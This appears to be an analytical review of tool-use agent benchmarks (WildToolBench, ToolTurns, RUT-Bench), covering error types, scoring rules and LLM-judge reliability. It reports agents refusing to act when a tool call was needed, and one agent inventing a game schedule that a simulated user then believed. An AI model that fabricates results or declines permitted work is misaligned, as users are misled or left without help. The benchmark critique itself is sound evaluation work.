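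These results give some reason to doubt the conclusion that user behavior matters more than complicated tasks. When a user naturally combines three small requests in one message, the agent faces the same planning problem that older benchmarks created on purpose. Gemini 2.0 Thinking also failed 22% of the dialogues' opening tasks, and GPT-5 failed 38%, even though these tasks depend on no earlier turn and involve no transition.

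### Why so few dialogues succeed

Most of the difference between 61% and 14% comes from requiring four successes in a row. If errors were independent, Gemini 2.0 Thinking would complete about 13% of the dialogues, the product of its success rates at the four positions (0.781 × 0.637 × 0.520 × 0.504).

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Predicted dialogues | Actual dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
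| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 78.1 | 63.7 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| o1 | 69.5 | 60.9 | 55.9 | 48.8 | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 55.1 | 46.1 | 45.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| ToolACE2-8B | 72.3 | 59.4 | 46.9 | 39.8 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5 | 62.1 | 50.0 | 45.3 | 39.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The prediction is close for four of the five models. GPT-4o completed somewhat more dialogues than predicted, probably because some dialogues are easier throughout. None of the five did much worse than independence would suggest, so the whole-dialogue scores give no evidence that sustaining a conversation adds difficulty. The success rates at each position are more informative.

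Small gaps at the top of the ranking also mean little. Gemini 2.0 Thinking completed 37 dialogues, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 36.

Yu and colleagues contrast the low scores on WildToolBench with those on earlier benchmarks, which they describe as close to saturated. Their own comparison only partly supports that description. Ten models scored between 25% and 66% on version 3 of the Berkeley leaderboard. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, GPT-5 reached 97%, but the other nine scored between 25% and 66%.

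### A correct history before every task

The meaning of the whole-dialogue score also depends on whether the agent sees its own earlier answers, including any mistakes, or a corrected record before each task. The WildToolBench paper does not specify which. In C³-Bench, Yu and colleagues supplied the correct earlier dialogue and tool calls and scored only the last task, so that one error would not cause others.

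WildToolBench almost certainly works the same way, because both papers report the same success rates for GPT-4o at the four positions: 72.66%, 55.08%, 46.09% and 45.70%. The scores of the other models tested in both papers match just as closely.

A WildToolBench dialogue is therefore more like four separate tests than one continuous conversation. An agent that fails the second task still begins the third as if it had succeeded. This explains why the independence formula works so well, and it means that an agent's earlier mistakes cannot cause the decline from the first task to the fourth.

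Like HammerBench, WildToolBench therefore can't test whether an agent recovers from its own mistakes. But its results are easier to interpret because every agent gets the same fourth task.

### Cautious and eager errors

Yu and colleagues sorted each model's failures into nine categories and reported them as percentages. The table converts the main ones to task counts, out of 1,024. The refusal column counts tasks in which the agent declined to act when it should have called a tool.

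| Model | Failed tasks | Refusal | Wrong function or missing information | Call when none was needed | Redundant call | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 399 | 98 | 32 | 13 | 92 | 164 |
| Grok-4 | 511 | 19 | 123 | 87 | 91 | 191 |
| GPT-5 | 521 | 83 | 68 | 36 | 165 | 169 |
| xLAM-2-70B | 525 | 34 | 161 | 90 | 23 | 217 |

Yu and colleagues call Gemini's profile "cautious" and Grok-4's "eager". Gemini often failed to act when it should have. Grok-4 rarely did, but it called the wrong function or acted without enough information almost four times as often as Gemini. The specially trained xLAM model was even more eager.

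The paper calls the error of using a tool when none was needed "wrong refusal", which sounds like the opposite. The counts for Gemini 2.0 Thinking, Grok-4 and xLAM-2-70B support this reading, because they exactly match the number of no-tool tasks that each model failed. A model that calls tools too readily would be expected to make this error, and Grok-4 made it 87 times, compared with 13 for Gemini.

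One error category combines choosing the wrong function with acting without a necessary detail. This is unfortunate in a test of hidden intent, because an agent needs to understand the tools better to fix the first error and ask the user to fix the second.

Gemini and Grok-4 misread details in the dialogue more often than they invented them. Wrong argument values caused about 12% of each model's failures, while invented values caused 4.5% of Gemini's and 6.5% of Grok-4's.

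GPT-5's most common error was making redundant calls. The matching program fails an agent for any call outside the legal orders, even a harmless repeated lookup. The Berkeley leaderboard and τ-bench ignore such calls if the final data is right. If every redundant call were harmless and WildToolBench ignored them all, GPT-5's task success would rise from 49% to 65% and Gemini's from 61% to 70%. Some of these calls were probably mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller. Still, strict matching could account for more than half of the gap between the two models.

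### Why later tasks are harder

All five models in the tables did worse as the dialogue went on. The mix of task types cannot explain this, because each type makes up a quarter of the tasks at every position. But other things change with position. Every task after the first depends on an earlier turn, long-range dependencies can only appear from the third task onward, and the agent has more dialogue to read.

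Researchers could separate these causes by writing each later task in two forms, one that depends on the dialogue and one that states everything, and running both at the same point in the dialogue. The machine-written drafts that the editors shortened would be a good start. A large difference between the two forms would show that agents struggle to recover details. If both forms became harder toward the end of the dialogue, its length would be the more likely cause.

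Long-range dependencies were the hardest of the three omission types, and no model completed more than half of the tasks that had them. The percentages in Yu and colleagues' results for C³-Bench imply that there are 179 such tasks and 589 with details closer by. Existing figures allow a rougher comparison of these two groups. The table shows success rates for each, first at all positions after the opening task and then only among third and fourth tasks.

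| Model | Long-range tasks | All other later tasks | Other third and fourth tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 46% | 58% | 54% |
| o1 | 46% | 58% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 51% | 48% |

Allowing for position reduces the gap from 8–12 points to 5–10. Most of the gap remains, so distance probably makes details harder to recover. But the long-range tasks could also be harder for unrelated reasons, since no task appears in both long-range and short-range forms.

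The WildToolBench and C³-Bench papers appear to swap the labels for partial information and coreference, so we can't tell from them which is harder. WildToolBench lists ToolACE2-8B's score of 56% under coreference, while C³-Bench lists it under omitted information. The discussion of which models "excel" at each type implies more certainty than the data support.

### Do changes of task type cause errors?

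Yu and colleagues found that success falls as the number of transitions rises, by up to 30% for some models. They suggest this may be because conversations with many transitions contain harder requests, or because models tend to repeat the kind of action they took before.

Position is a third possibility. A first task has no transitions before it, while a task can have three only if it comes fourth. The balanced design makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose transitions had no effect at all and Gemini 2.0 Thinking's success depended only on position. If each task is grouped by the number of transitions before it, the averages would be:

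| Transitions before the task | Number of tasks | Expected success from position alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 340 | 74% |
| 1 | 324 | 59% |
| 2 | 252 | 51% |
| 3 | 108 | 50% |

This is a fall of about 23 points with no transition effect. Without the first tasks, which cannot follow a transition, the fall would be about 10 points. Yu and colleagues may have grouped whole dialogues instead, which would remove the effect of position, but then the group with no transitions would contain only four dialogues. Neither grouping reliably estimates the effect of changing task type.

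Comparing fourth tasks with each other would be more convincing. Of the 256 fourth tasks, 64 follow a task of the same type and 192 follow one of a different type. Both groups have the same position and the same mix of types. The published results do not include this comparison, but other researchers could make it using the full records Yu and colleagues have released for all 57 models.

### Repeating the previous kind of action

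The second explanation, that models repeat themselves, has better evidence. According to Yu and colleagues, an agent that has just called a tool tends to call one again, and one that has just made parallel calls tends to make more. Since the agent receives a corrected history, it would be copying actions it did not take itself.

C³-Bench in effect includes a paired test of this. Yu and colleagues ran the same tasks twice. In one run, the agent saw only what the user and the assistant had said earlier. In the other, it also saw the tool calls and their results. The table gives success rates on two types of task.

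| Model | One call, earlier calls hidden | One call, earlier calls shown | No tool, earlier calls hidden | No tool, earlier calls shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.7% | 60.2% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.6% | 57.8% | 50.8% | 63.3% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 49.2% | 62.1% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Watt-8B | 41.0% | 61.7% | 92.2% | 78.1% |

Watt-8B and xLAM-2-8B, small models trained for tool use, fit the explanation. When the calls were hidden, the history looked like a plain-text conversation, and the models often replied in plain text even when they should have called a function. When the calls were shown, the models called functions more often, which helped when a call was necessary and hurt when it was not.

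GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on both types. They seem to have used the extra information without simply copying the pattern. On tasks that followed an earlier one, all 19 models listed scored 1 to 12 points higher overall when they were shown the calls.

The differences in the table are too large to be chance. First tasks have no earlier calls to show, so any difference between the two runs on them is noise, and that difference was never more than about 3 points. First tasks also make up a quarter of each column, so the table slightly understates the effects.

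Yu and colleagues also tested whether showing the calls did more harm in dialogues with more transitions. For each model, they counted the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In about two-thirds of the models, the balance moved toward new errors as transitions increased. Comparing each task with itself removes much of the difference in difficulty. But dialogues with more transitions are also longer on average, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of transitions from that of length.

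The evidence therefore supports the claim that some models, particularly small specialized ones, tend to imitate earlier actions. It is much weaker for the more specific claim that parallel calls lead to more parallel calls, for which the papers give no figures. Larger models and models that reason before they answer were less affected by transitions.

### The near-zero Llama scores

Four Llama models ranked near the bottom. Llama 3.3 70B completed 3.5% of the one-call tasks and none of the multi-call or clarification tasks. Qwen3-0.6B, with less than a hundredth as many parameters, completed 46% of the one-call tasks.

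Llama 3.3 70B completed only 18% of the opening tasks, so conversation is unlikely to explain its low score. A mismatch between the model's output and the test software is more plausible. If a model writes a sensible call in a format the software does not recognize, the software treats the call as ordinary text. WildToolBench used each model's own calling format, and many open models ran through a standard software library with a limit of 512 tokens per reply.

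Two other results point to the setup. In the first version of the test, Yu and colleagues reported that the same Llama model scored 29.3% on one-call tasks. xLAM-2-70B, a Llama model further trained in tool use, had the highest one-call score of all 57 models, at 64.5%. The extra training surely improved its skills, but also taught it a consistent format.

The error categories do not show how many of Llama 3.3 70B's failures were tool calls that the software did not recognize. Refusals made up 62% of the failures, and unrecognized calls would probably be counted as refusals. But another 20% were redundant calls, so the software must have recognized some of the model's calls. Someone would have to read the raw replies to be sure. Until then, these scores are poor evidence about Llama's ability to follow a conversation, and they should not count toward averages across models.

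### Newer models

All 57 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the project's website still lists only those models. The statement that no model exceeds 15% therefore applies to that generation.

A related benchmark gives a rough idea of the progress since then. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) introduces ToolBench-X, which also has parallel, sequential and mixed tasks, but its tools sometimes fail or return faulty results. GPT-4o scored 35% on parallel tasks and 34% on mixed ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 47% and 44%. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, a 2026 model from ByteDance, scored 59% and 52%.

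These figures are some evidence that newer models are better at organizing several calls, but they cannot be converted into WildToolBench scores because unreliable tools add a different kind of difficulty. Even modest gains of this kind would have a large effect on whole-dialogue success. If Gemini 2.0 Thinking's success rate were 15 points higher at each of the four positions in a dialogue, the predicted share of completed dialogues would rise from 13% to about 32%.

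## ToolTurns: vague first requests and follow-up questions

In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a simulated user responds to whatever the agent says, including its mistakes. WildToolBench instead gives the agent a corrected history before every task, so the agent never has to continue from its own earlier answers. Each of the 2,620 ToolTurns dialogues opens with a deliberately vague request, and the user then makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation.

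ToolTurns appeared in November 2026 and uses 1,827 of ToolBench's web services, from 47 categories. *ToolDial* had already used similar services for 11,111 generated dialogues. In these, the agent must ask for missing details, but *ToolDial* tests agents on recorded conversations.

### Building a vague request

Gholami and colleagues generate each problem in four steps:

1. A program picks a starting set of functions. The set comes from a single service, from several services in one category, or from a themed collection that spans categories. The program discards sets with fewer than three functions.
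2. If the set has several services, there is a 50% chance that the program merges it with a second set, which may come from other categories.
3. The program adds every other function that the chosen services offer.
4. GPT-4o-mini writes a natural-sounding request that these functions could answer, leaving out details that a call would need. It also lists two to four of the missing details as concrete values, such as "Paris" rather than "city".

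About three-fifths of the problems (1,588) involve more than one service, and 1,023 of those span more than one category. The agent can choose from 26.5 functions on average, many of them irrelevant to the request.

The withheld values serve the same purpose as a τ-bench customer's private instructions, but a model can produce thousands of them. The drawback is that a problem has no reference answer, so an LLM judge has to decide whether the agent succeeded. The agent also receives stored replies from StableToolBench instead of calling live services. Where no stored reply exists, a language model makes one up.

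### "There's a big game coming up soon"

In problem 2610, the user has heard about a big game and asks when it is. The withheld values are NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October. The agent has 48 functions from three services: a basketball database, a web search and a geographic database. The basketball database may return an error, games from past seasons or another team's games. The agent has to find out which game the user means and then decide which data to trust.

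| Agent | Did it ask which game? | First answer | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes, after one web search | Lakers against Celtics on October 31, 2024 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Season opener on October 5, 2026, start time unconfirmed | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | A playoff game on July 10, 2026 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | Three home games in October 2026, with invented dates | 0 of 3 |

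Seven of the nine agents failed the first request. Gemma passed because it ignored a list of Milwaukee Bucks games and took its dates from a search result. Those dates were in 2024, while Opus's search pointed to 2026. The judge checks answers against the tool results the agent received, so a pass doesn't mean the game exists.

Opus failed because the simulated user had asked for the exact date and time, and Opus said it could not confirm the time. This honest partial answer received the same verdict as GPT-OSS's invented schedule. The simulated user believed the date GPT-OSS had made up, then asked about the game's start time and food.

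### A simulated user in two parts

The simulated user is Qwen3-32B, run with two sets of instructions. One tells it to answer the agent's questions, using the withheld values where they are relevant. The other tells it to write the next request once the agent declares the current one finished. That request must add something new and need only one function. In both roles, the model can see the available functions but not the agent's calls or their results.

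Only the part that answers the agent's questions receives the withheld values, so an agent that guesses and declares the request finished never receives them. The judge doesn't receive them either. If an agent answered the "big game" request with the date of a football final, nothing in the judge's input would show that the user meant the Lakers.

ToolTurns doesn't directly score whether the agent asked for what it needed. Opus called its function for messaging the user an average of 0.86 times per dialogue, so it never called the function in at least 14% of dialogues. It probably asked nothing in those, even though every dialogue opens with a vague request.

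### Checking and fixing the user's messages

The simulated user also makes mistakes. After GPT-4o-mini gave up on finding the Lakers' schedule, the user announced a home game against the Sacramento Kings on October 28, though no such game had appeared in the dialogue. The instructions given to the simulated user forbid it from attributing invented facts to the agent, but not from inventing facts itself.

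Gholami and colleagues try to catch faulty messages before the agent sees them. A checker looks for eleven kinds of fault, including repeating an earlier request, ignoring the agent's question and claiming to have received information that the agent never gave. If it finds any, a fixer rewrites the message. Qwen3-32B writes, checks and fixes the messages, which may explain why the checker missed the Sacramento game.

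To measure the effect, Gholami and colleagues took 1,272 unrevised messages from a separate set of 322 dialogues. The checker flagged 543 of them, and the fixer changed 536. A simple program then counted defects in both versions of each changed message, with the preceding dialogue held fixed. The total number of defects fell from 335 to 197. The revised message had fewer defects than the original in 167 cases and more in 37.

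The program looks for some of the same faults as the checker, so this result partly shows the system meeting its own standard. A blind human comparison is more independent. It favored the revised message in 76 of 120 pairs, or 63%, but the benefit depended on what the checker had found:

| Fault reported by the checker | Revised message preferred |
|---|---|
| Ignored what the agent had said | 26 of 34 |
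| Did not move the task forward | 34 of 45 |
| Only reused an earlier sentence pattern | 27 of 47 |
| Too wordy | 5 of 19 |

Reused sentence patterns were the only fault in 40% of flagged messages, but fixing them made little difference to human readers. Shortening wordy messages seems to have made them worse, probably by removing useful content.

Two of the three researchers had earlier added a similar step to *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), a test in which a simulated user asks a coding agent to repair software. With the step, 97.5% of dialogues contained no user faults, compared with 82.5% without it. The largest improvement was in simulated users claiming to do things they could not do, such as running code. Such claims are easier to define than a stale phrase, and so easier to catch.

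These repairs barely change automatic ratings of whole dialogues. An LLM judge rated the ToolTurns user 0.862 out of 1 without the checker and fixer, and 0.871 with them. It rated GPT-4o-mini 0.858 in the same role, though GPT-4o-mini named only half as many specific things per message. This kind of rating favors vague users, because a user who never mentions a particular team or product can't get one wrong.

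### Results for nine models

The table gives the percentage of requests and dialogues that each agent completed. The last column is a separate quality rating from 0 to 1.

| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All requests | Whole dialogues | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 39.8 | 0.809 |
| GLM-5.2 (744B) | 74.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 67.9 | 37.7 | 0.685 |
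| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 36.4 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 33.9 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 29.0 | 0.709 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 60.9 | 29.3 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 25.1 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 26.0 | 0.817 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 55.2 | 24.9 | 0.693 |

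Models newer than Opus 4.8 exist, so these scores don't show the best that agents can do now. Size mattered little among the open models. Gemma 4 nearly matched GLM-5.2, which has about 24 times as many parameters. GPT-OSS also served as the judge, so its own scores warrant extra caution.

If success on each request were independent of the others, Opus's 69.6% success rate per request would give a whole-dialogue success rate of 0.696³, or about 34%. It completed 39.8% of dialogues. For every agent, multiplying the success rates at the three positions gives a figure 6 to 8 points below its actual whole-dialogue score.

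Successes and failures therefore cluster. One likely reason is that all three requests in a ToolTurns dialogue use the same services, so a broken service can spoil all of them. An agent that understands the user early may also find the follow-ups easier. The scores can't separate these explanations.

### Why follow-ups score lower

All nine agents did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. The drop from the first request to the second follow-up ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 16.2 for GPT-OSS, and most of it came at the first follow-up. Because of how their judge works, Gholami and colleagues warn against concluding that agents struggle to carry information forward, which WildToolBench's decline by position might also suggest.

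The judge sees only the part of the dialogue that belongs to the current request, along with the tool calls made for it. In problem 1515, a user asks about a cryptocurrency wallet. A function returns 2.50 ETH and 3,000 USDC, and Gemma reports these figures correctly. The user then asks for a breakdown of the assets. A different function returns an empty list, and Gemma repeats the earlier figures. The judge marks them as fabricated because it can't see the first function's result.

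The judge's accusation is wrong, but failing Gemma may still have been right, because one function reported thousands of dollars, the other reported nothing, and Gemma didn't mention the conflict. A verdict can therefore be correct even when the judge explains it wrongly. Gholami and colleagues have not measured how many verdicts would change if the judge saw everything.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop wrongful accusations could explain. A keyword search found accusations of unsupported content in 7.3% of failed first requests and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. The agents failed 32% of first requests and 41% of follow-ups on average, so the accusations affected about 2.3% of all first requests and 6.7% of all follow-ups. If every extra accusation led to a good answer being marked as failed, these errors would explain 4.4 points of the average 8.5-point drop. The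 true share could be lower, because some accusations were surely justified, or higher, because a keyword search misses cases.

There are other reasons for caution. An opening request can have many acceptable answers, while a follow-up usually asks for one particular thing. Agents also face different follow-ups, because these depend on each agent's own dialogue. Part of GPT-OSS's large drop comes from how it formatted its answers. In 56% of its dialogues, it wrote an answer as ordinary text instead of calling the function that ends a request. The request then stayed open, the user kept talking, and the judge scored whatever answer came last. In problem 2610, the judge scored a reply about food as the answer to a question about the start time.

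Rejudging the same dialogues with the complete record of tool results would show how much of the drop comes from the judge. Until someone does this, the drop is weak evidence that requests are harder when they depend on earlier turns.

The judge can also mark a correct answer wrong because a tool returned a faulty result. When a user asked Opus to convert a meeting time in September, the conversion function didn't account for daylight saving time and returned 8 am Pacific. Opus gave the correct time, 9 am, and failed because its answer didn't match the function's.

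### High ratings for unhelpful dialogues

ToolTurns also rates the quality of each dialogue. Correctness counts for 30% of the rating, consistency, relevance and efficiency for 20% each, and adaptability for 10%. The nine agents' rankings by quality and by task success had a correlation of only 0.23. Nine agents are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but individual cases show that the two measures can differ widely.

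GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality rating but the second-lowest task success. It made 3.6 service calls per dialogue, compared with 17.4 for GLM-5.2. It made no service calls for 28% of first requests, and succeeded on only 44% of those.

In problem 140, the user wants to know about Samsung's Galaxy S23, but the list of phone brands breaks off at Lenovo, before reaching Samsung. GPT-5.4-mini gave up on all three requests and received a quality rating of 0.925. Opus explained that the phone data was unreliable, then described the phone from its own knowledge. It passed all three requests but received a lower rating of 0.60. Most users would probably prefer Opus's answer for a well-known phone, though it would be dangerous for a model to answer a question about a bank balance from its own knowledge.

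The rating rules help explain the mismatch. An agent that never calls a tool gets full marks for efficiency, "even if tools should have been used". If it also makes no claims about tool results, it gets full marks for consistency and correctness. These three marks give it a rating of 0.7 even if it scores zero for relevance and adaptability, and four of the nine agents averaged less than that. King and Flanigan likewise found no clear relationship between how natural a coding agent's dialogue was and whether it fixed the software.

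### How far judges agree with people

Gholami and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on task success with human ones and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the judge and a person each passed 60% of requests, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.68 would then mean they agreed on about 85%.

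Similar benchmarks report similar figures. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends ToolSandbox to images, and its judge agreed with the majority of three experts 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.709. In *EverydayBench* (2026), the judge's average kappa with two annotators was 0.628, almost as high as the annotators' kappa of 0.642 with each other.

Judges seem to do better when they have a precise description of success. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gives its judge grading notes for each part of a task and reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. The clearest evidence comes from the Meituan LongCat Team (2025), in *VitaBench*, a set of food-ordering, shopping and travel tasks. Its judge reads a long dialogue in overlapping sections, marks off a checklist of requirements and carries the results forward. The team removed parts of this method one at a time:

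| Judging method | Kappa with human verdicts | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist, read in sections | 0.828 | 20% |
| Checklist, whole dialogue at once | 0.604 | 19% |
| No checklist, read in sections | 0.018 | 91% |

This method would be hard to copy completely in ToolTurns, since nobody knows the follow-ups in advance. But the withheld values could be a short checklist for the first request, and the judge could carry earlier tool results forward.

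Using several judges may help identify doubtful verdicts. In *RideWay* (2026), a panel of three judges agreed with a human annotator on 93% of unanimous verdicts but only 79% of split ones. However, voting doesn't necessarily correct errors. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a majority vote over three judgments agreed with people no better than a single judgment did.

A good kappa also can't rule out the blind spot in ToolTurns, because a person who reads only the same part of a dialogue as the judge would also call Gemma's wallet figures invented. *MultiVerse* deals with this by counting every disagreement with the human reviewers as a judge's error, even when the judge erred because it lacked necessary information.

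## RUT-Bench: the same task with clear and difficult users

Every ToolTurns dialogue opens with a vague request, so its scores can't show how much better the agents would do with a clear one. RUT-Bench, released in June 2026, makes that comparison with seven versions of each task. In one, the user is clear and cooperative. For the other six, a language model rewrote the same messages to make the user difficult in a particular way. The tools, the starting data and the correct result stay the same, so comparing the versions of a task tests the effect of the user's behavior.

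The 234 tasks make 1,638 items, which run in 59 simulated systems from 11 fields, including healthcare, finance, online shopping and travel. Language models designed these systems, wrote them as working Python programs and generated the tasks.

### How often users are difficult

The developers based their six kinds of difficult user behavior on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. A language model labeled 1,000 of these conversations and found at least one of the six behaviors in 22.6%. The developers instructed the model to judge only the user's messages, assign at most two labels, and assign none if the evidence was weak.

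With 1,000 dialogues, chance could move this figure by about 2.6 points either way, and the labeling model's mistakes could move it further. WildChat users were also talking to a chatbot, and missing details are harder to identify in a request for a poem than in a request to cancel an order. The figure counts whole dialogues, so one vague message is enough for a long conversation to count as difficult. The share of difficult messages is probably lower.

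### One request written seven ways

The table applies the rewriting rules to a made-up request for a calendar agent.

| Version | What the rewriter does | How the request might read |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Nothing | "Please move Thursday's budget review with Dana to 3 pm." |
| Underspecified | Removes essential details | "Can you move the review with Dana?" |
| Overloaded | Buries the request in irrelevant detail | "The new blinds still haven't come. Anyway, Thursday's budget review with Dana should be at 3 pm. The last one ran over because of the projector." |
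| Invented parameter | Asks for an option that doesn't exist | "Move Thursday's budget review with Dana to 3 pm and switch on its quiet-room mode." |
| Switching goals | Adds a competing request | "Move Thursday's budget review with Dana to 3 pm. Wait, who's coming to lunch on Friday? Never mind, the review first." |
| Contradictory | Adds conditions that can't all hold | "Move Thursday's budget review with Dana to 3 pm, but keep it in the morning." |
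| Hostile | Adds anger or pressure | "I shouldn't have to ask twice. Thursday's budget review with Dana, 3 pm, now." |

The hostile version gives the cleanest comparison because the rewriter must keep the meaning exactly the same. An underspecified request contains less information, so the agent has a different problem to solve. In the example, the agent could find the day of the review by searching the calendar, but not the new time.

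### Three conditions for success

An agent passes an item only if it meets three conditions:

1. It makes all the required calls. For some lookups, the benchmark accepts an equivalent function.
2. It makes the calls in a permitted order. This usually means looking something up before changing it.
3. The system's data ends up as it should, with the right meeting at the right time.

Some tasks also forbid particular actions.

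Unlike τ-bench, RUT-Bench would fail a calendar agent that moved the right meeting by guessing its internal ID instead of looking it up. Requiring the lookup is reasonable because the next guess might be wrong, but it means some failed runs may still have given the user the right outcome.

### Results for clear and difficult users

The developers tested 19 models, all from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed and the averages for three groups of models.

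| User | GPT-5.4 | Five proprietary models | Seven large open models | Seven smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 44.0 | 42.9 | 36.4 | 16.4 |
| Switching goals | 41.5 | 39.3 | 31.0 | 12.6 |
| Hostile | 37.2 | 38.1 | 31.6 | 12.6 |
| Overloaded | 38.5 | 35.9 | 28.6 | 12.0 |
| Contradictory | 40.2 | 33.7 | 29.1 | 11.6 |
| Invented parameter | 35.5 | 31.8 | 26.5 | 11.3 |
| Underspecified | 24.8 | 23.5 | 17.8 | 7.3 |
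| All versions | 37.3 | 35.0 | 28.7 | 12.0 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score. Underspecified requests lowered the success rate of every model and were the hardest version for 17 of the 19. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-27B, did slightly worse with invented parameters.

Hostility lowered scores much less, by about 4 to 5 points in each group. The effect is probably real, because 18 of the 19 models did worse with hostile users. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which completed four tasks instead of three.

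The developers conclude that stronger models are more resilient, which is true in relative terms. Averaged over the six difficult versions, the proprietary models lost 21% of the success rate they had with clear users, while the smaller models lost 32%. But the proprietary models lost more percentage points, 9 against 5, because their success rate with clear users was higher.

The results give less support to the claim that each family of models has its own weak spot. According to the developers, Claude models are particularly fragile when constraints conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 97 completed tasks to 65 in that case, its second-largest drop after underspecified requests. But Claude Opus 4.6 lost more tasks to invented parameters than to conflicting constraints.

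Difficult users also make up a far larger share of the overall scores than of the WildChat data. They appear in six of every seven benchmark items but only 22.6% of the labeled WildChat dialogues. If the benchmark used the WildChat proportion, and the six behaviors were equally common, GPT-5.4 would score about 42% instead of 37%.

### Why agents fail even with clear users

GPT-5.4 failed 131 of the 234 tasks (56.0%) when the user was clear, and 62.7% of items across all seven versions. Difficult user behavior therefore accounts for only about a ninth of its failures. Even on the underspecified versions, about three-quarters of the failures would remain if GPT-5.4 did as well as it did with clear users.

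To find other causes, the developers had a language model sort every failed run from four of the models into five categories. Tool calls in the wrong order were the largest category for all four. The developers see this as overconfidence, because the agents often changed data before looking up the information they needed.

Some of these failures may come from the scoring rules instead. The category also covers agents that skipped a required lookup or used one that the benchmark does not accept as equivalent. According to the classifier's instructions, some functions with names starting in "get", "search" or "list" count internally as changes to the data, so an agent that appears to be looking something up could fail for changing data too soon.

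Rescoring the same runs on the final data alone would show which agents did the wrong thing and which reached the right result through different steps. If many failures became successes, the 44% ceiling with clear users would reflect the benchmark's rules more than the agents' abilities.

### A question gets no answer

In the underspecified calendar request, the user doesn't give a new time. A sensible agent would find the meeting and ask for one. But RUT-Bench fixes the user's messages in advance, and the rewriter must keep the same number as in the clear version, so it can't add a reply that supplies the time. The correct result is still a meeting at 3 pm, and an agent that asks and waits fails because it has changed nothing. The error classifier counts this as "premature termination".

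Each item has one, two or three user messages, and the average is 1.69, so between 31% and 66% of items must have only one. In those items, the agent has no earlier conversation from which to infer a missing detail, so it has to find the detail with its tools or guess. The developers' conclusion that models struggle to infer details from preceding context can therefore apply only to items with two or three messages.

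It is unclear how many underspecified requests omit a detail that the agent cannot recover from the dialogue, because RUT-Bench's instructions are not fully consistent. The rewriter may leave out details that the agent could recover only by asking for clarification. A separate set of checking instructions requires every value to be recoverable from the dialogue, except in tasks designed to need a question, but it allows messages that leave values "mildly implicit". The more unrecoverable details there are, the less the 19-point drop for proprietary models measures their ability to understand vague users.

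Contradictory requests have the same problem. The rewriter's instructions call for conflicts that "require clarification or scoping instead of blind execution", but the correct result is the same as in the clear version. An agent would therefore fail if it asked whether the review should be at 3 pm or in the morning, but pass if it ignored the second condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score could have dropped so much on these requests because it asked more questions rather than because it understood less.

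An LLM judge rates whether agents asked for clarification when they needed it, but its ratings don't affect the success rate. A fairer test of underspecified requests would add one scripted reply with the missing value, as the Berkeley leaderboard does, or use a simulated user who can answer.

### Difficult customers who still give every detail

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated user that is designed to eventually give the agent everything it needs. The software divides the user's goal into pieces of information and tracks which ones the user has given. If the user tries to leave early, the software makes the user supply the rest. A language model checks the conversation afterward, and the software reruns the conversation if anything is missing.

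The simulated user can be cooperative or behave in one of four difficult ways:

- **Impossible requests.** The user adds requests that the agent's tools can't fulfill, such as a window seat when the booking function has no seat option.
- **Small talk.** The user raises unrelated subjects and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience.** The user may become angry when the agent reports a failure or takes too long, and then stays hostile.
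- **Incomplete messages.** The user writes very little, such as "Book train, 2", or sends a message before finishing it, such as "I want to res". The software treats the missing part as unsent, so the user gives it later.

Shim and colleagues ran five agents through 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, an older collection of dialogues about restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains. Each agent attempted every task four times. The agents were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 70B, which are older and mostly weaker than the leading models on RUT-Bench. The table gives their average success rates.

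| User | τ-bench | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 29.7% | 61.0% |
| Incomplete messages | 27.8% | 49.5% |
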